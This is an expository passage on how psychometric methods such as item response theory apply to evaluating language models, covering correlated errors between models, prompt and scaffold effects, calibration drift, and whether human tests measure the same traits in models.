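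Statisticians can still calculate standard errors by imagining a process that generates models. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) do this for model families in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, though they describe the families as a working grouping, not a probability sample. Their estimates approach the true values as the number of families grows and the number of models per family stays fixed. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) makes the stronger assumption that all the models' abilities are independent, which is hard to defend when several models come from one developer.

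*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) instead treats the models as fixed, because researchers usually choose them deliberately and don't want to generalise to a population of models. This is the safest choice for a comparison with people. The result then concerns 40 named models tested in a particular month, and applying it to other models requires a separate argument.

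It is also unclear whether one language model corresponds to one person or to a population, as *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) points out. Since a model can give different answers to the same question, a researcher could treat its answer probabilities as the shares of a population choosing each option, or ask it to play many people. The evidence for using models as substitute populations is poor. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared the survey answers of 37 models with those of real people and found the models' answers too consistent, too uniform and too similar from one model to another. On the paper's overall measure of similarity to human data, the best model scored 0.81. A statistical method that used other people's answers and no language model scored 0.82, and real answers from the same people scored 0.89.

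### Why different models make the same mistakes

Models share mistakes for several reasons. Fine-tuned versions of one base model inherit the gaps in its knowledge. In *distillation*, developers train one model on another's outputs, including the wrong ones. Most developers also train on much of the same web text, so otherwise unrelated models can learn the same common errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. The average was 60% for 71 models on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, and 42% for 349 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Choosing among the wrong options at random would give 33% and 13%.

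But wrong options are rarely equally tempting. Suppose again that 35% of people choose one wrong option and 5% choose each of the other two. Two people who independently get the item wrong will then pick the same option 63% of the time. An average of 60% therefore doesn't show that models' answers depend on one another. The same caution applies to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), in which the models that failed an item chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Such agreement still matters in practice. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of those items right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

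A fairer baseline varies by question. For each pair of models, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the remaining models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question match, then looks for pairs that agree more often than this. Agreement above the baseline suggests a link between the two models, not just a tempting wrong option.

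Kim and colleagues' pairwise comparisons are better evidence of dependence than their averages. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, and an analyst who removed related models by name would have kept both.

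More accurate models were also more likely to choose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, even after allowing for company and architecture. Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging. The agreement may also arise because strong models' remaining mistakes fall mostly on items with very tempting wrong options or wrong answer keys, where any two strong test takers would agree.

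Unrelated people's right and wrong answers correlate across test items because everyone does better on the easy ones. If two pupils each have a 90% chance on half the items and a 30% chance on the rest, their results have a correlation of 0.38 without any copying. IRT accounts for this through the difficulty of each item. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested 17 models that answer questions about images and found that their answers were worth fewer than three independent votes. Item difficulty may explain part of that result, but it alone would not explain why the correlation averaged 0.67 within model families and only 0.53 between them.

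Family labels don't always show which models make similar errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked models for rough estimates of quantities. On its main dataset, the errors of different models correlated at 0.59, and two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than models from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found no consistent benefit from mixing families when models act as judges. The errors of two judges trained from one base model with different random seeds correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Clustering models by their answers is therefore a useful check on grouping them by developer.

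An item can be difficult for most current models because they learned the same mistake from their training data. If nearly every developer trained on the same wrong claim about a historical date, an item about that date will be hard for nearly every model, and adding more current models won't change the difficulty estimate. The item really is difficult for these models, but it might be easy for a model trained on different text.

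Models with similar overall scores can also succeed on different tasks. The five best models in Turkel and colleagues' study each passed between 50.6% and 51.7% of attempts. The study counted a task as solved if a model passed most of its attempts at it. By that measure, 58 tasks were solved by at least one of the five models, but only 27 by all five. If the models had differed only by chance, the expected numbers would have been about 47 and 37. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash were 0.1 percentage points apart overall but differed significantly on 17 tasks, with one model doing better on eight and the other on nine.

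### One set of weights, several abilities

*Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a test taker's ability stays the same during a short test that teaches them nothing new, even if their answers vary. In one way this is truer of language models than of people, because a model doesn't get tired and its weights, the numbers set by training, don't change while it answers. It is less true if the model receives the whole test in one conversation, because its earlier answers can influence its later ones.

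The weights are only part of what produces a score, however. The prompt, the available tools, the sampling settings and the amount of reasoning allowed all contribute. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, write the score on an item as

$$\text{score}_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \varepsilon_i$$

where θ is the model's true score on the item, *s* is the effect of the item's wording, *r* is the effect of settings such as temperature, *g* is the effect of the context, such as a system prompt, and ε is random error. Repeating the test under the same conditions averages out only the random error. To recover θ, Jo and Wilson assume that wording effects cancel out over all the natural ways of phrasing a question. A benchmark usually contains just one phrasing of each question, so they have no chance to cancel.

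The size of these effects varies greatly with the task. On MMLU, Messing found that accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated average. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in the originality of the models' output but only 4% of the variance in how many ideas they produced.

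For a comparison of difficulty orderings, a setting that helps equally on every item is harmless. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, assume this kind of effect for coding agents, which consist of a language model and a scaffold:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_{\text{model}} + \theta_{\text{scaffold}} - b)}}$$

A scaffold that adds one logit raises the chance of success from 50% to 73% on one task and from 12% to 27% on a harder one, but it never changes which task is harder. With this formula, Ge and colleagues predicted the results of new pairings of models and scaffolds significantly better than a baseline that used each task's average success rate.

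Extra reasoning can change the ordering. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested 11 small and medium-sized open models on 1,040 planning problems. The models either answered directly, reasoned first, or worked as agents that kept notes in files. The researchers found that two abilities explained the results better than one, and combined them by multiplication:

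$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_1 - b_1)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_2 - b_2)}}$$

The first ability covered tasks such as deciding which actions are possible and what they would change, and the second covered tasks such as deciding whether a goal can be reached. Larger models and more reasoning raised the first ability but barely affected the second. Suppose a model is one logit above an item's difficulty on the first ability and two logits below it on the second, which gives it a 9% chance of success. Reasoning that adds two logits to the first ability raises this only to 11%, while the chance of success on an item that depends almost entirely on the first ability rises from 73% to 95%. The order of items by difficulty then differs with and without reasoning, even though the model's weights are the same.

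Huang and colleagues counted each combination of a model and a condition as a respondent. This is reasonable for measuring a condition's effect, but the combinations aren't independent test takers, just as a pupil who sits an exam with and without a calculator is still one pupil. An analyst can estimate a separate ability for each combination but should group the results by model when calculating standard errors.

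Messing averages over paraphrased prompts, since they should all measure the same thing, but recommends treating a switch from direct answers to step-by-step reasoning as a separate design factor because it may change what the item measures. Tools and scaffolds need the same treatment when models are compared with people. For safety tests, *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes inferring an agent's behaviour from the bare model's answers as a strong assumption with no established support.

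### Differences between respondents and processes inside them

An ability scale summarises differences between respondents, but it doesn't show that any one respondent contains a matching mechanism. Suppose a model's skills at arithmetic and translation both rise with the amount of computation used to train it, and each skill also varies independently, with a quarter of the variance that computation produces. Across models, the two skills have a correlation of 0.8 (1/1.25), and a single "general ability" describes the results well. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, the correlation is zero, and teaching one of them more arithmetic need not improve its translation.

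Sühr and colleagues raise the possibility that scores on real benchmarks correlate mainly because larger models trained on more data do better at everything. The same reasoning applies to people. Pupils who have had more schooling tend to know more history and more chemistry, but that doesn't mean they use the same mental process for both subjects.

A process can also be present in every respondent without producing a dimension. If every model handled negation in exactly the same way and so made the same mistakes, their handling of negation would not contribute to the differences between them.

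A measurement that reflects a process in people may reflect something else in models. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, give the example of processing speed, which psychologists treat as an indicator of intelligence in people. Smaller language models typically respond faster without being more capable. Jo and Wilson suggest that how much computation a model allocates to a question may be more informative than its response time, which depends heavily on hardware and network delays.

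To learn about a model's processes, researchers have to look inside it or change it. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier called a *linear probe* to judge from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was valid. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models' own stated judgements. The models therefore contained information that wasn't reflected in their answers. This result doesn't show that the two planning abilities exist as separate mechanisms. A more direct test would be to train a model on one kind of planning task and check whether it also improves on the other tasks assigned to the same ability.

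### How calibrations age

An item that a typical model answers correctly half the time becomes nearly saturated once typical models are three logits stronger. Its parameters may still be correct, but the analyst needs more than five times as many such items for the same precision. This can happen quickly. Cai and colleagues describe how the Open LLM Leaderboard, which began in 2023, had moved to harder benchmarks by 2024 because models had begun to saturate the original ones.

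Exposure in training is a worse problem because it affects some items more than others. If a question and its answer spread across the web, the question becomes easier for new models, while an equally hard question that stayed private does not. Psychometricians call such changes in difficulty *item parameter drift*. To detect it, an analyst can give old and new models the same mixture of published and private items and look for differential item functioning (DIF) between the two generations. This check needs results from older models, but *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators rarely rerun benchmarks on them.

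A model can also change while keeping the same name. The roadmap gives GPT-3.5's estimated ability on a safety benchmark as −0.63 in January 2023, 0.99 in June and 0.02 in November. A single test in June would have overstated the ability of the version people were using in November.

Human difficulty orderings also depend on the population and its schooling. A long-division problem may be easy for children who practised it last month and hard for adults who have relied on calculators for 20 years. Säuberli and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, since most of the NAEP pupils are native English speakers and the Cambridge test takers are not. A model's difficulty ordering can therefore match that of one group of people but not another.

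A second human group with different schooling would make the comparison with models more informative. If the difficulty orderings of pupils taught under two curricula correlate at 0.6, a correlation of 0.5 between pupils and models is less remarkable than if the two groups of pupils correlated at 0.95. The usual human ceiling comes from splitting one population at random, so it doesn't measure how much schooling changes the ordering.

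### The case for and against human tests

Sühr and colleagues compare giving a human test to a language model with attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. Similarly, a model can get a score on an intelligence or personality test that doesn't mean what it would for a person. Researchers designed and calibrated these tests on people, so they have to show that a test measures the same trait in models before they interpret a model's score as they would a person's.

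A plausible score on a personality test isn't enough to show that a model has a human-like personality. Such tests often include statements with opposite meanings, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and reverse the scoring of one of them. On a five-point scale, a model that strongly agrees with both gets a 5 and a 1, which average to 3. Average human scores in one reference sample lie between 2.89 and 3.66, so a comparison of averages could hardly count against this model.

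Sühr and colleagues want researchers to test *measurement invariance*, which requires that people and models with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of answers. A DIF analysis tests invariance one item at a time, but it can't detect a disadvantage that affects every item equally.

Sühr and colleagues' argument is strongest for personality and general intelligence, and it also counts against placing a model at a human percentile. It is weaker against a plain accuracy score, and they accept benchmarks as a way to rank models.

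Zhuang and colleagues defend the methods of psychometrics more than human tests themselves. They want evaluators to estimate item parameters from models' answers, then choose the most informative items for each new model. A shorter test would save a lot of computing time, since a full run of one model on HELM can take more than 4,000 GPU hours. The Stanford roadmap reports that about 31 well-chosen items were enough to measure models' ability with 95% reliability on a safety benchmark of 4,985 items.

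Calibrating on models avoids the objection to using human parameters, but the ability estimates still depend on which models the calibration includes. Zhuang and colleagues interpret a model's ability of 1.6 as 1.6 standard deviations above the average of those models. If adding stronger models raises the average to 1 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the same model's ability becomes 0.5. Adaptive testing also saves time by skipping items that look too easy for a model, but its most surprising failures would appear on those items.

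Wang and colleagues also recommend psychometric methods but warn against simply giving models human tests. They propose identifying the abilities that explain AI systems' results, writing items to measure them, and checking that the scores are consistent and predict something useful. Sühr and colleagues ask for something close to this, so the two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wang and colleagues are more optimistic about the benefits. They expect that an evaluator who had measured communication, clinical reasoning and problem-solving could confidently predict how well a system would work as a medical assistant without testing it on specific tasks. Such a prediction would be risky unless the evaluator had already shown that these scores predict how well similar systems do medical work.

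*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) treats AI systems as "psychometric subjects" with measurable patterns of behaviour, without assuming that they are psychological subjects in the human sense.

Jo and Wilson ask evaluators to define capability before they calculate it. One evaluator may mean an average score and another a 2PL ability. A third theory treats capability as a list of skills that a test taker either has or hasn't mastered. Under this theory, an item such as 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction, and being very good at one can't make up for lacking the other. Jo and Wilson don't consider any of these theories best for every purpose. Their request is easy to meet and would prevent some arguments between evaluators who use "ability" for different quantities.

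The Stanford roadmap goes furthest in treating human testing and model evaluation alike. In both, researchers infer ability from a response matrix that is usually mostly empty, and they have to deal with abilities that change, through teaching for people and further training for models. Truong and colleagues consider the problem of filling in missing answers largely solved for both people and models. They consider predicting the difficulty of new items feasible in some areas, and simulating new respondents still an open research problem.

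The roadmap makes a good case for sharing statistical methods without overstating what they guarantee. It describes parameter invariance as "an aspiration" that depends on the IRT model being correct, and notes that language models are far more varied than typical groups of human examinees. But two problems can have the same mathematical form even if their scales measure different things, just as temperature and income can both follow a normal distribution.

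### Whether prediction is enough

A more modest defence of IRT doesn't claim that ability is a real property of a language model, and requires only that IRT predict answers outside the data used to fit it. This defence works well for many practical uses. An evaluator who wants to estimate a model's full benchmark score from 100 items needs accurate predictions but doesn't need a theory of how the model thinks. Ge and colleagues used features of coding tasks, such as the problem statement and the tests that a solution has to pass, to predict how agents would do on new tasks. A benchmark designer could use such predictions to choose tasks of suitable difficulty before paying for any agent runs.

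Accurate prediction does not establish what the scale measures. In Huang and colleagues' study, an IRT model with one ability predicted 84.7% of held-out answers correctly, and their preferred model with two abilities predicted 86.1%. An evaluator interested only in prediction might reasonably choose the simpler model, but only the two-ability model supports the conclusion that extra reasoning improves one kind of planning and not another.

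The numbers on the scale can also change while the order of the items stays almost the same. When Turkel and colleagues replaced their prior with a much weaker one, the range of task difficulties grew from about 5 logits to about 27, but the two sets of difficulties had a Spearman correlation of 0.999. The discriminations shrank correspondingly, so "two logits harder" can mean very different things in two analyses of the same answers.

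Predicting well within each group also doesn't show how item difficulty for pupils relates to item difficulty for models. Separate calibrations could predict pupils' and models' answers well even if the two difficulty orderings were unrelated.

A more relevant test is to predict held-out models' answers twice, once with difficulties estimated only from people and once with difficulties estimated from other models. If the human difficulties predict about as well, they are useful for these models, even if people and models solve the items differently. If they predict much worse, the gap is the predictive accuracy lost by treating the models as human test takers.
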